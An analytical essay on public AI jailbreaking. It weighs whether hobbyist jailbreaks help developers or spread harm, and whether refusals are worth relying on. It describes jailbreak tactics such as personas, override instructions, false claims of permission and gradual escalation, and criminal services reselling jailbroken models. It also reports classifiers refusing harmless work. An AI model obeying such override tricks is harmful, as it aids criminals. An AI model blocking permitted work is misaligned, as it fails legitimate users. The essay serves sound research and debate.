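OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea in March 2023, writing that "democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models" and that the company was considering a bounty or a network of red-teamers. A spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from how they used them. Anthropic (2025) invited people with "demonstrated expertise in identifying jailbreaks" to apply to its bounty programme and thanked the security community for helping to make AI systems safer.

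These statements show that the companies value outside testing, but not which public jailbreaks they used. *WildTeaming at Scale* notes that developers of leading models keep their safety training data private, even when they release the models' parameters. Pliny said on Latent Space that Anthropic had trained "pretty heavily" against an old template for Claude 3 Opus, so Pliny had to modify it for Anthropic's 2025 challenge. This is one jailbreaker's inference from what stopped working, but it is plausible because Anthropic has said that it put training examples for its classifiers into the style of known jailbreaks.

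Kumar's case is better documented. He gave Vice several prompts that had produced harmful answers from GPT-4. When reporters tried them again a week later, some of the answers had changed, including one that had given instructions for self-harm and now gave advice on recovery. Kumar also found that his attack no longer produced hate speech as easily, and concluded that "work has been done". OpenAI did not comment. It could have learned of the weakness from public posts, Kumar's attempt to contact the company or its own logs. The episode therefore suggests a quick patch but doesn't show that publication caused it.

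Heather Frase, a CSET researcher who had been on OpenAI's red team for GPT-4, told Freethink that jailbreaking helps only if people disclose what they find, preferably to the company first. It is unclear how far Albert did this. When people asked why he wasn't telling OpenAI first, he replied in his newsletter that the company already knew about many of these weaknesses and that Kumar had tried to contact it weeks before. But Freethink reports him saying that he and Kumar had shared their jailbreaks with OpenAI and posted them only after weeks without a response. That can't fully account for the GPT-4 jailbreak, which Albert posted roughly two days after the model came out. Kumar may have reported an earlier version that worked on GPT-3.5.

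### From Jailbreak Chat to Anthropic

Albert is the clearest example of an AI company hiring a hobbyist. Three months after he defended jailbreaking in his newsletter, he announced in *Anthropic's first prompt engineer* (2023) that he had joined Anthropic. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Interpreter*, he helped test Claude 3 and describe its behaviour before launch. He now leads Claude Relations, which helps developers build products with the model, according to his speaker profile at the conference organiser AI Engineer.

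His career suggests that jailbreaking skills carry over to other work with models, since someone good at getting past a model's training may also be good at getting useful work from it. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic hired him to find jailbreaks, because neither his title nor his announcement mentions red-teaming and his current job is mostly about products.

Pliny's contract work is harder to assess, because Pliny named no clients in the VentureBeat interview. Pliny's group, BT6, claims in *Frontier AI Red Team* that its methods have "shaped how the industry approaches AI security". This is advertising, and checking it would require a named method and a named company.

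### PrompTrend and the claim of early warning

Another claim is that the forums provide early warning because jailbreaks circulate there before formal tests find them. *PrompTrend* describes an attempt to build a system that would let developers use this warning. From January to May 2025, the system collected possible jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and security forums, using a keyword filter and then a language model to judge relevance. It found 352 candidates, of which 312 were readable and 198 were different enough from one another.

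Software then reworded each prompt in 71 ways, for example by translating it or adding an emotional appeal, and sent the results to nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of the tests produced clearly harmful content. Prompts from Discord had the highest success rate, at 2.8%. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers classed another 44.9% of responses as neutral, a category for ambiguous answers and partial compliance, so a looser definition of success would have raised the rates.

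The paper also reports success rates of 11% for low-risk prompts and 17% for moderate-risk ones, but does not explain why these are so much higher than 2%. The main results come from 199,368 tests. The paper attributes that number partly to retries, but it is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and the higher rates come from 22,152 tests, which is 312 × 71. The researchers therefore probably tested all 312 readable prompts, including the near-duplicates, and for the higher rates counted a reworded prompt as successful if it worked on any of the nine models. If so, about one reworded prompt in seven worked on at least one model, and the prompts are more useful to someone watching for new attacks than the 2% rate suggests.

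Even the low rates have several possible explanations. Some prompts may never have worked, and automatic rewording may have spoiled others. Developers may also have patched some of them already, in which case a low rate would be a sign the process was working. PrompTrend can't distinguish between these explanations because it tested the prompts at only one point in time. Its design allows for retests after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but the researchers had not yet run them.

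The snapshot also means that nobody measured how much warning the forums gave. That would require knowing when each jailbreak appeared online and when the developer first knew of it. The paper's main example is DAN, which hobbyists had been refining for months before academics analysed it. According to the notes for the Latent Space episode, hackers found gradual escalation obvious years before academics wrote about it, but the notes include no dated example. Academic papers are a poor guide to what a company knew, since its own red team may have found the same weakness and published nothing.

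None of the 198 prompts counted as high-risk. The researchers suggest that people keep the most serious jailbreaks in private or criminal groups, which would leave a developer who watches public forums without warning of the attacks that matter most. But the scoring would hide some of these attacks even if people did post them. Each prompt's score was

0.33 × harm + 0.33 × sophistication + 0.33 × adoption by the community

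with each part running from 0 to 100, and high risk began at 67. A new jailbreak with full marks for harm and sophistication, but no adoption yet, would score 66. The system therefore can't rate a jailbreak as high-risk until it has begun to spread, which is a serious fault in an early warning.

PrompTrend gives little support to the idea that public forums are full of powerful jailbreaks that developers haven't seen. The forums may still be worth watching for the occasional prompt that works, but someone has to test a great many others to find it.

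### Old tricks and an audience

Critics can fairly say that hobbyists repeat themselves. PrompTrend removed more than a third of its readable prompts as near-duplicates. On The Cognitive Revolution episode *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*, Albert made a similar point about his own work. He said that OpenAI had fixed the original persona prompts and that a newer jailbreak that worked on GPT-4 was "just a slight variation off that theme".

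The forums are not unusually repetitive, however. *WildTeaming at Scale* found 510 clusters of tactics in 666 DAN-type jailbreaks, compared with 280 in a set of 1,400 other templates and 162 in 400 prompts written by PAIR. The chat logs contained far more clusters, but they also supplied about 25 times as many prompts as the DAN collection. Repeated copies of the same prompt add very little, but a slight variation can still be informative. If it works after a patch, the developer knows that the patch stopped a particular wording and left the weakness in place.

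Hobbyists also post for an audience. SessionGloomy wanted to outdo the other DAN makers' posts, and Albert wrote in *Report #5* that jailbreaks are "flashy and grab the attention of the casual observer". His post about the GPT-4 jailbreak had over 1.4 million views, and the attention brought him newsletter subscribers. Anyone can copy a jailbreak prompt and check that it works, whatever the poster's motive, but wanting attention probably affects which failures people look for. A chatbot that swears or explains how to make a weapon gets more attention than one that gives slightly worse advice to some users, so a company that relied on the community would hear mostly about the first kind of failure.

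### Unpaid work and the power to ban

If the hobbyists are doing a company's testing, one can reasonably ask why it doesn't pay them. In March 2023, according to Vice, OpenAI accepted bug reports but offered no money for them. It announced a bounty programme the following month, but excluded jailbreaks. Albert wondered on The Cognitive Revolution whether the company's earlier encouragement had been "lip service".

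OpenAI also kept the right to punish the people it was encouraging. The spokesperson who told Metz that the company learned from users who pushed its models also said it would warn or suspend users who repeatedly sent prompts that broke its policies, and might ban them. A company has good reason to keep this power, since a criminal's prompts may look the same as a hobbyist's. But hobbyists can't know in advance whether the company will punish them, and they have a lot to lose. Pliny, for example, told VentureBeat that they used ChatGPT or Claude in "just about every facet" of their online life. Other companies can also act against jailbreakers, as Reddit did when it closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

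The complaint about pay is weaker for people who jailbreak models mainly for fun. Albert told The Cognitive Revolution that fun was his "prevailing reason", and he would have written many of his prompts anyway. The complaint is stronger for someone who spends weeks on a difficult jailbreak and reports it privately, because that person gives up the attention a public post would have brought. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to ban people who test in good faith, would reduce the risk but wouldn't pay them for their time.

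Companies have since begun to pay for some of this work. But Anthropic's May 2025 programme was open only to people it invited, and OpenAI's biology programme requires a non-disclosure agreement. Neither pays people to publish jailbreaks so that others can build on them, which is the practice Albert was defending.

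## The case that it spreads dangerous capabilities

Finding a jailbreak may take skill and many failed attempts, but once it is published, anyone who can copy and paste can use it. A public library of jailbreaks therefore helps people who could never have found one, as well as researchers and developers. In *Malla*, a study of chatbots sold to criminals, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) warn that sellers can build these chatbots from public jailbreaks.

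### One author and many readers

This argument gets stronger as safeguards improve, because the harder a jailbreak is to find, the more a published one helps people who couldn't find it themselves. Walkerspider tested DAN in under two hours, whereas the players in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge spent thousands of hours and only four passed every level. If one of the four had posted the winning prompt, a reader could have used it within minutes.

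Readers can use a universal jailbreak for harm its author never intended, and only a few of them need to be dangerous for this to matter. If one in 10,000 of r/ClaudeAIJailbreak's 37,000 weekly visitors intended serious harm (an invented proportion), that would be three or four people a week. The library could still reach those people even if the interviews with playful, curious hobbyists are accurate.

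Authors also can't recall the copies of a prompt if they lose interest in it or regret it. In autumn 2023, Lin and colleagues told Poe and FlowGPT that the two sites were hosting 198 chatbots that would produce malicious material. The following March, 87 of the 125 on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available.

But a prompt that stays online may stop working. Lin and colleagues started with 744 public jailbreaks from earlier research, and only 96 passed a test on GPT-3.5. An attacker needs just one working prompt, but someone has to find the prompts that work and replace any that a patch blocks. This takes time and some skill, which gives sellers a reason to offer the result as a service.

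Ordinary computer security offers a precedent. Andy Piazza of Unit 42, a threat-research team at Palo Alto Networks, compared criminal AI tools with Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, according to Digital Watch's *Underground AI tools marketed for hacking raise alarms among cybersecurity experts*. Developers made both programs for security testing, and criminal groups now widely abuse them. The comparison is good evidence that such tools reach criminals, but it doesn't settle whether releasing them was a mistake, because testers use them too.

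### The criminal chatbots of 2023

Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. They found 14 services offering help with malware, phishing emails or scam websites, and obtained working samples of nine. Three other sellers took payment and delivered nothing. One of those three, WormGPT, received $28,325 in under two months, which is better evidence of demand for criminal chatbots than of their availability.

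Four of the nine samples relied on jailbreaks. Another four used models with few or no restrictions, and the last ran on GPT-3.5 without an identified jailbreak. (The paper's summary lists one of the jailbreak services, EscapeGPT, as using an unrestricted model, but its detailed analysis traces it to GPT-3.5 and recovers part of a jailbreak.) Three of the services without jailbreaks ran on older OpenAI models that would write malicious code on request. All three stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024.

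EscapeGPT has the closest link to hobbyists. The researchers got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, which gave the model a persona much like one on Jailbreak Chat. EscapeGPT went on sale in August 2023, months after Albert opened that site, so its seller may well have copied the prompt from it. The seller may instead have found the prompt elsewhere, since many of the site's prompts came from other forums. The researchers did not establish who copied whom.

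They also compared code from the services with code that GPT-3.5 wrote under public jailbreaks. Their measure was Jaccard similarity:

elements that both pieces of code contain ÷ elements that either piece contains

A score of 0 means the pieces share no elements, and 1 means they contain the same elements. Code from the service MakerGPT scored 0.205 on average against code from public jailbreaks and 0.174 against code from the other services. Its closest match with a public jailbreak's output scored 0.84. Lin and colleagues see results like these as a sign of how useful public jailbreaks could be to criminals.

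That is reasonable, but the comparison can't show where a service got its jailbreak. Evil-GPT used no jailbreak, yet its code was also closer to the public jailbreaks' output (0.198) than to the other services' (0.169). Language models often write similar code in response to the same request, however the user gets them to comply. The closest matches are even weaker evidence, because the researchers had 3,908 responses from public jailbreaks to compare with and only 146 from the services.

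The 198 chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT were much more closely connected to the jailbreaking hobby, since jailbreakers also published their prompts on FlowGPT. All but two of the 198 ran on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and nearly all had a jailbreak that the researchers could read or extract. Those on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots.

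It is less clear how many of these chatbots were connected to crime. The researchers searched for relevant keywords, used software to flag inappropriate descriptions, and kept a chatbot if it gave at least one usable malicious answer in three attempts at a request. A hobbyist's persona that would answer anything could easily qualify. The usage figures also don't show what people asked. They are good evidence that people packaged jailbreaks for others and that these were popular, but not that the users were criminals.

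Lin and colleagues also looked for victims. They checked the services' malware against a database of earlier reports, and compared the phishing material with 71 real emails and 36,343 real web pages. Nothing matched closely enough to attribute to a service. This search could find only close copies of the researchers' own samples, so it would have missed most real use. They then published the 182 jailbreaks they had recovered to help developers improve their filters, but this also made more working prompts available to anyone.

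### Kriminal and the resale of Grok

Selling access to somebody else's model has remained common. Cato Networks, a security company, traced tools on hacker forums to models from xAI and Mistral, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*. The security company Rapid7 reports that FraudGPT, which dates from 2023, has also moved towards reselling jailbroken commercial models.

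A recent example is Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot for criminals that anyone can find through Google. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, by the security company ThreatDown, reports that the site's code listed Grok as the main model for all chats. The chatbot also identified itself as Grok when the researchers asked. Kriminal adds the same instructions to every request, telling the model to answer without restrictions. Paid plans cost from $12.99 to $99 a month.

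The code also lists Anthropic's Claude for longer material, but SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that the chatbot did not confirm this and that the code doesn't show how Kriminal got access. Kriminal claims over 18,400 messages from over 2,300 active users, or about eight messages each. SecureWorld treats these figures as unverified, and they are small even if accurate.

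This case is clear evidence that a jailbreak can become a product for people with no skill at writing one. ThreatDown doesn't say where Kriminal's jailbreak came from, and its source would be hard to trace. The part ThreatDown published combines a persona with an instruction to disregard earlier limits. That approach has been so common since DAN that the seller could have copied the jailbreak from a forum, bought it or written it in a few minutes.

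### Trim and the leaked system prompt

More is known about the origins of a tool by Trim, a pseudonymous Russian-speaking criminal. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes Cato Networks' research on him. In March 2026, Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language crime forum with six techniques for getting Claude Opus to write malware, and said his income depended on them. In June he returned with AI Pentest Checker, a tool that searches websites for weaknesses and uses Claude Opus 4.8 to analyse the most serious ones.

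Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, describes the tool as a commercial product. Trim hoped to make money from it, but at launch he offered free access to the first 50 testers and was looking for partners. Neither Mascellino nor Maor reports any sales or victims. Maor, whose company did the research, dates the tutorial to 13 March, while Mascellino gives 31 March.

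Trim presented the six techniques as his own tested methods, and Maor reports no link to the hobby community. One of them is a form of gradual escalation, which he could have learned from hobbyists or from published research. Trim gave the tutorial away because he was new to the forum and wanted to earn its members' trust. Another member replied with technical details confirming that the methods worked. Criminals evidently share jailbreaks for status, much as hobbyists do, and can build their own collection of them.

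The tool may be connected to Pliny. Trim said he had adapted the instructions it gives Claude from a leaked system prompt for Fable 5. Pliny had posted what they described as the model's full system prompt on X and GitHub within about a day of its release on 9 June, according to *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*, in the newsletter alphasignalai. Trim announced his tool on 21 June, so he had time to use Pliny's version.

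But Trim had other possible sources. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports that on 10 June, a Russian-speaking criminal called d4rm3an claimed on another crime forum to have extracted the same system prompt and got around it. Anthropic also publishes its models' system prompts, as Willison points out. Maor's account doesn't show which source Trim used.

Even a proven link to Pliny would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because a system prompt is not a jailbreak. Maor argues that an attacker who knows the exact rules can work around each one. Knowing the rules may help a little, but Trim was using the prompt with a different model, and Fable 5's cyber safeguards include classifiers that don't depend on the system prompt being secret.

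ZeroFox found other criminals offering jailbreaks. One Telegram user claimed to have them for nearly all the major models, and a member of the crime forum Exploit said that Telegram channels and bots were selling them cheaply. d4rm3an shared a complete jailbreak file with a demonstration and explanatory notes. ZeroFox did not confirm that any of these worked, and some could be renamed copies of hobbyists' prompts. People charge for jailbreaks, which suggests that at least some buyers can't find what they need for free or don't want to spend time looking.

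### Stolen keys and false claims of permission

The most detailed company evidence comes from Anthropic. In 2025, a criminal used Claude in an extortion scheme against at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and emergency services, according to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, involving suspected state spies, extortion gangs and political activists.

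Many of the attackers used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think-tanks. Suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole keys from companies they had broken into and used one of them for about three weeks in further attacks. The security company Sophos also found a seller offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and Trim's tutorial recommended a dealer who sold Claude keys for $4.

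A stolen key gives the attacker free use of the model and makes the activity look like the customer's. It also makes bans less effective, because an attacker who loses one key can buy or steal another. The attacker still has to get the model to comply, however. Anthropic's accounts of these hacking cases describe how people got access in much more detail than how they overcame refusals, and none of them identifies a prompt from a hobbyist forum.

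Anthropic describes capabilities spreading through public software. Several of the attackers used PentAGI or similar programs, which anyone can download and which let a model carry out many stages of an attack with little supervision. This nearly fits the diffusion argument, since one group's engineering became available to much less skilled people. But these programs organise the model's work, and Anthropic does not present them as jailbreaks.

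The most direct evidence on how criminals get past refusals comes from Talos, Cisco's threat-research group. Coding tools such as Claude Code keep a record of what the user types, and Talos collected records that attackers had left on computers. Most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks. In one case a model kept refusing, so the attacker switched to an uncensored one, which did the work.

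This is strong evidence against the idea that criminals need a public library. The researchers could read what the attackers wrote, so a long prompt copied from Reddit or Pliny's collection should have been easy to spot. The main weakness is that Talos could study only attackers careless enough to leave their records behind, and more careful ones might use better jailbreaks.

A US government test also suggests that getting past refusals need not take long. In May 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They got around the safeguards on all four and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive (Gliha and Freeman, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, 2026). It took them less than half a day (Raw Story, *Chatbots tricked into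 plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail*, 2026). The test is not an example of criminal misuse. If that speed is typical, a public jailbreak would save a capable attacker less than half a day, but it might make a bigger difference to someone who would otherwise give up.

Some criminals would rather avoid jailbreaks altogether. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription service whose selling point is that customers don't have to jailbreak anything. Kriminal, a similar service, falsely advertises itself as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". Sellers presumably make these claims because their customers consider jailbreaks unreliable. Trim's tutorial also suggested other models to use when Claude refused, including an open-weight model with its restrictions removed.

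### Harm without a trace

The weakest part of the case against the community is that none of these cases proves a hobbyist's jailbreak led to a particular crime. EscapeGPT comes closest, but the researchers found only a similar prompt, with no record of anyone copying it and no victim.

People who hold this view can reply that an untraceable jailbreak can still cause harm. Someone who copies a prompt has no reason to credit its author, and after a few changes or a sale through Telegram, its origin may be impossible to trace. If half of all misuse cases involved a public jailbreak, and investigators could identify it in only one in twenty of those, the chance that ten independent cases would reveal no link would be (1 − 0.5 × 0.05)^10, or about 78%. On those assumptions, failing to find a link in ten threat reports would be weak evidence that public jailbreaks weren't used.

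This reply works well for Kriminal and for Anthropic's cases, where outsiders have seen little or none of what the attackers typed, but less well for Talos, whose researchers could read the prompts. The attackers might still have learned from public discussion that claiming permission works on models, because hobbyists had been posting prompts that claimed special authority since early 2023. But lying about having permission is much older than chatbots, and most criminals could think of it without help.

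Monitoring also finds only some of the people who misuse models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the increase. The 832 were only the banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, and nobody knows how many other malicious accounts went undetected.

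The people who benefit most from a public jailbreak may be among the hardest to catch. An attacker who experiments leaves a series of refused requests in the developer's logs, whereas someone with a working prompt may succeed at once. But the developer can search for exact copies of a well-known prompt, so a criminal with a good private jailbreak has a reason to keep it off the forums.

The attackers used models with weaker cyber safeguards than Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, on which Anthropic found no malicious hacking. If a false claim of permission is enough to get past a weaker safeguard, attackers gain little from a published jailbreak. They would gain much more from one that defeated a safeguard that resists such claims. A record of mostly simple attacks on less protected models is therefore a poor guide to what a universal jailbreak for Fable would do.

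Developers are in the best position to test whether public jailbreaks spread dangerous capabilities, because they have the misused accounts and the dates of their conversations. They could separate the reusable jailbreak wording from the harmful request, as Piet and colleagues' monitor does, and check whether that wording had already appeared in public. If banned accounts began using it more soon after a hobbyist posted it, that would be good evidence of harm. Guru and colleagues sorted the 832 accounts' activity into 482 techniques, but these describe what people used Claude to do, not how they got it to comply.

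## The case that refusals are the wrong place to look for safety

Pliny and some other jailbreakers think refusals get in the way of honest users and stop few determined ones, so breaking them does little harm. They reject the assumption, shared by the hobbyists' defenders and critics, that refusals protect people. Some security researchers hold a milder version of this view. A policy paper on the site Educated Guesswork calls guardrails "modestly effective" on models that a company hosts, but says it is impractical to stop sophisticated users, who can turn to open-weight models.

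This view combines three arguments, each of which can be true without the others. The liberty argument is that adults should decide what they ask. It would matter most if refusals worked perfectly, because nobody could then get around them. The futility argument is that anyone a chatbot refuses can use an open-weight model, so refusals could be futile even if nobody had any right to the information. The priorities argument is that protection belongs in the physical world and in the systems around the model. Controlling dangerous materials could be a better use of money than improving refusals, even if refusals stopped some attackers.

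### Who decides what an adult may ask

In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript* (2025), Pliny says that information "wants to be free and it probably should be in most cases". This argument depends on three assumptions: adults can judge information for themselves, receiving an answer is not in itself a harm, and a few companies should not settle moral questions for everyone. Pliny emphasizes the last one most. Because so many people now rely on chatbots to make decisions, Pliny also publishes the models' system prompts, comparing them to a list of ingredients.

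The liberty argument is strongest when a refusal has little to do with protecting anyone from the user. After Anthropic agreed to make Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development requests visible, Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that it would be much better to drop that category of refusals entirely.

The case against relying on refusals is weakest when the answer could hurt someone else. A right to risk your own life doesn't include a right to help with endangering others. Pliny allowed for "maybe a few exceptions" but did not name them. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives child sexual abuse material as one exception, because it is harmful whatever the user does with it. Most people in this debate would accept some exceptions, so they mainly disagree about how many and who should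 choose them. A company may also decline to supply something that people are free to look for elsewhere, as a bookshop can.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Models now rarely refuse the harmless requests in the older standard tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) put 7,664 prompts to six models, including 5,914 harmless ones from tests of over-refusal, and found the best-known of those tests "close to saturated", which leaves little room for improvement. The researchers still collected 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about real institutions, each of which Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries. They chose these questions because they had been refused, so the set doesn't show how common such refusals are.

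Many recent complaints concern classifiers, which the study counted separately. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, users reported that it blocked innocuous prompts. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026). That figure includes correct blocks, but these were probably a small minority. Suppose one session in 10,000 was dangerous and the safeguards triggered in 4% of sessions. Even if they caught every dangerous session, only one in 400 interrupted sessions would have been dangerous.

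Anthropic expected many of these errors because it had made Fable 5's safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers for AI development requests. After Anthropic narrowed the biology block in August, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Falling back to a weaker model makes little difference to someone asking about a blood test, but a researcher may need the abilities that the classifier blocks.

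Pliny told TWiT about a chemist, apparently a university professor, who ran a non-profit developing AI research agents and could no longer use Claude because a classifier kept blocking harmless work. Pliny jailbroke the model to get the information. This is only one anecdote, but it fits a general problem with refusals. A skilled jailbreaker can get past a mistaken block that stops most honest users.

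Pliny also argues that guardrails "lobotomize" models, making them less capable. The evidence for this is weaker. Guardrails do make a model less useful for the tasks they block, but *WildTeaming at Scale* found that more safety training did not reduce general abilities, and adding a classifier does not change the main model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The futility argument holds only if an unrestricted alternative exists, it is good enough for the attacker's purpose, and the attacker will switch to it. Pliny told Latent Space that a seasoned attacker would "just switch models", but told TWiT that it might be "a different story" if the leading companies were far enough ahead of open-weight models to keep control.

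In 2026, three organisations measured how far open-weight models trailed the best closed models, which only their developers can run or alter. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's CAISI, tested the same model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* later measured its successor, GLM-5.3. All three organisations looked for the date when the best closed models had reached a similar level.

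| Source | Ability tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |

AISI had found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed models in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed. Open-weight models were also cheaper. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it matched.

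Refusals were a small obstacle for testers, even with the models' safety training intact. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks but complied after testers repeated the request a few times. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused to develop working attacks on software when the task did not sound malicious.

Abilities that are six months old can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Better refusals in Claude or ChatGPT would not have prevented this.

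But even when the lag is short, the difference in ability can be large. In one CAISI test, models had to build attacks from known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, which both date from April, two months earlier. AISI says its own estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those two models' jumps in hacking ability.

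The hacking results are also weak evidence about biology. Anthropic judges that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they "could not find anywhere else". If that is right, this person could not yet get those capabilities by switching models. Some scepticism is reasonable because the assessment also justifies Anthropic's own restrictions, but blocking biologists loses the company business in a field it considers especially promising.

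Even if open-weight models catch up, a refusal can delay access. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in July, effective refusals give defenders six months to prepare. AISI also describes the gap as time to prepare. The delay is useful only if defenders act in time, and a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week while a hospital can't. But the same article also reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself during a breach.

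### Friction and layered defences

It is also uncertain how many attackers would switch. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. Most of the AI adoption it found involved mainstream products rather than tools made for crime. It also reports encouraging evidence that guardrails have "real effects" in stopping new kinds of harm from growing. This is good evidence that refusals have some use, at least against ordinary cybercriminals. The study did not focus on spies or serious organised criminals, who are less likely to give up.

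Other findings from the same study suggest that refusals matter less than AI companies might hope. Low-skilled criminals got little from coding assistants, because ready-made attack scripts already worked well for them. Hughes and colleagues also think people overstate the role of jailbroken models in teaching newcomers to hack, since newcomers value the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge.

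Sander Schulhoff, who ran HackAPrompt, takes a harder line in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. He reports that guardrails slowed the people in its live challenges but did not deter them. Those contestants had come to break guardrails, though, and someone with a passing curiosity about explosives might give up much sooner. Schulhoff also argues that there are so many possible prompts that a filter catching 99% of them would still miss an enormous number. He is right, but an attacker still has to find one that works, which takes time.

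Layered defences are meant to make that search take more time and effort. Anthropic accepts that making a model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so it combines refusal training, classifiers and later analysis of misuse. If refusal training stops 90% of harmful attempts, a classifier stops 90% of the rest, and monitoring catches half of what remains before the attacker can use it, then 0.5% of attempts get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5). The real figure could be much higher, because this assumes that the layers fail independently, and a prompt designed to get past the model's refusal training may get past the classifier too.

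In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues propose measuring the effort needed to get past safeguards. In their example, a hypothetical developer has red-teamers estimate this effort, then uses the estimate in a model of how much the AI would help people who want to misuse it. Having to spend 200 hours finding a jailbreak might deter nearly everyone who would give up after ten, but it would hardly hinder a state weapons programme.

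This is a good reply to the claim that a safeguard must be perfect to be useful, although people who read a published jailbreak don't have to spend the 200 hours themselves.

### Protection outside the model

Pliny told TWiT that governments should prevent people from making methamphetamine by restricting sales of a key ingredient, as they already do. Pliny expects the same approach to work for AI's newer dangers. The argument holds only if causing harm takes more than information and someone can intervene after a person has that information.

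Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful version of this argument. A phishing email may contain nothing more suspicious than a request to open an attachment before a deadline. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never sees. To refuse all phishing emails, the model would have to refuse ordinary emails too. An email scanner can check the attachment and the links, so Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model. Their argument doesn't depend on jailbreaks, since an attacker can get the email with an innocent-looking request.

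Schulhoff applies similar reasoning to companies that build products on other people's models. A shop's chatbot adds little danger by answering a forbidden question if the customer could get the same answer from the underlying model. An assistant with access to email is riskier, so a company should limit what it can do. One that only needs to summarise messages should not be able to send any. But Schulhoff accepts that AI companies can prevent harmful answers from their own models, and thinks it is easier to teach a model never to discuss certain weapons than to teach it when to send an email.

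*AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies to *AI safety is not a model property* by arguing that some protections belong in the model and others around it. This seems right, because outside defences have gaps too. Controls on chemicals can't stop a cyberattack, for example, and a hospital targeted by one may have poor security. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that defences outside the model impose "a great cost" on the rest of society.

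Their biology example is less convincing now. In 2024, they argued that information about making pathogens was already online and that the laboratory work was the hard part. Anthropic says Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support with others. An attacker would still need materials and a laboratory, but the model may help with some of the work that used to be a barrier.

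Purchase controls also conflict with a strict version of the liberty argument, because they restrict adults too. Pliny can reply that a limit on buying one chemical interferes less with people's thinking than a limit on what they may ask. That distinction is reasonable, but anyone who relies on it accepts that adults can face some restrictions.

Some of the developers' newer safeguards follow the priorities argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think misuse is far easier to identify from an account's history than from a single request, because an analyst may have hundreds of requests to examine. Anthropic has introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to its models with fewer restrictions on biology. Knowing who the user is provides some of the context that the model lacks. Neither account monitoring nor user verification works once someone downloads a model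 and runs it privately.

### Publishing everything or not bothering

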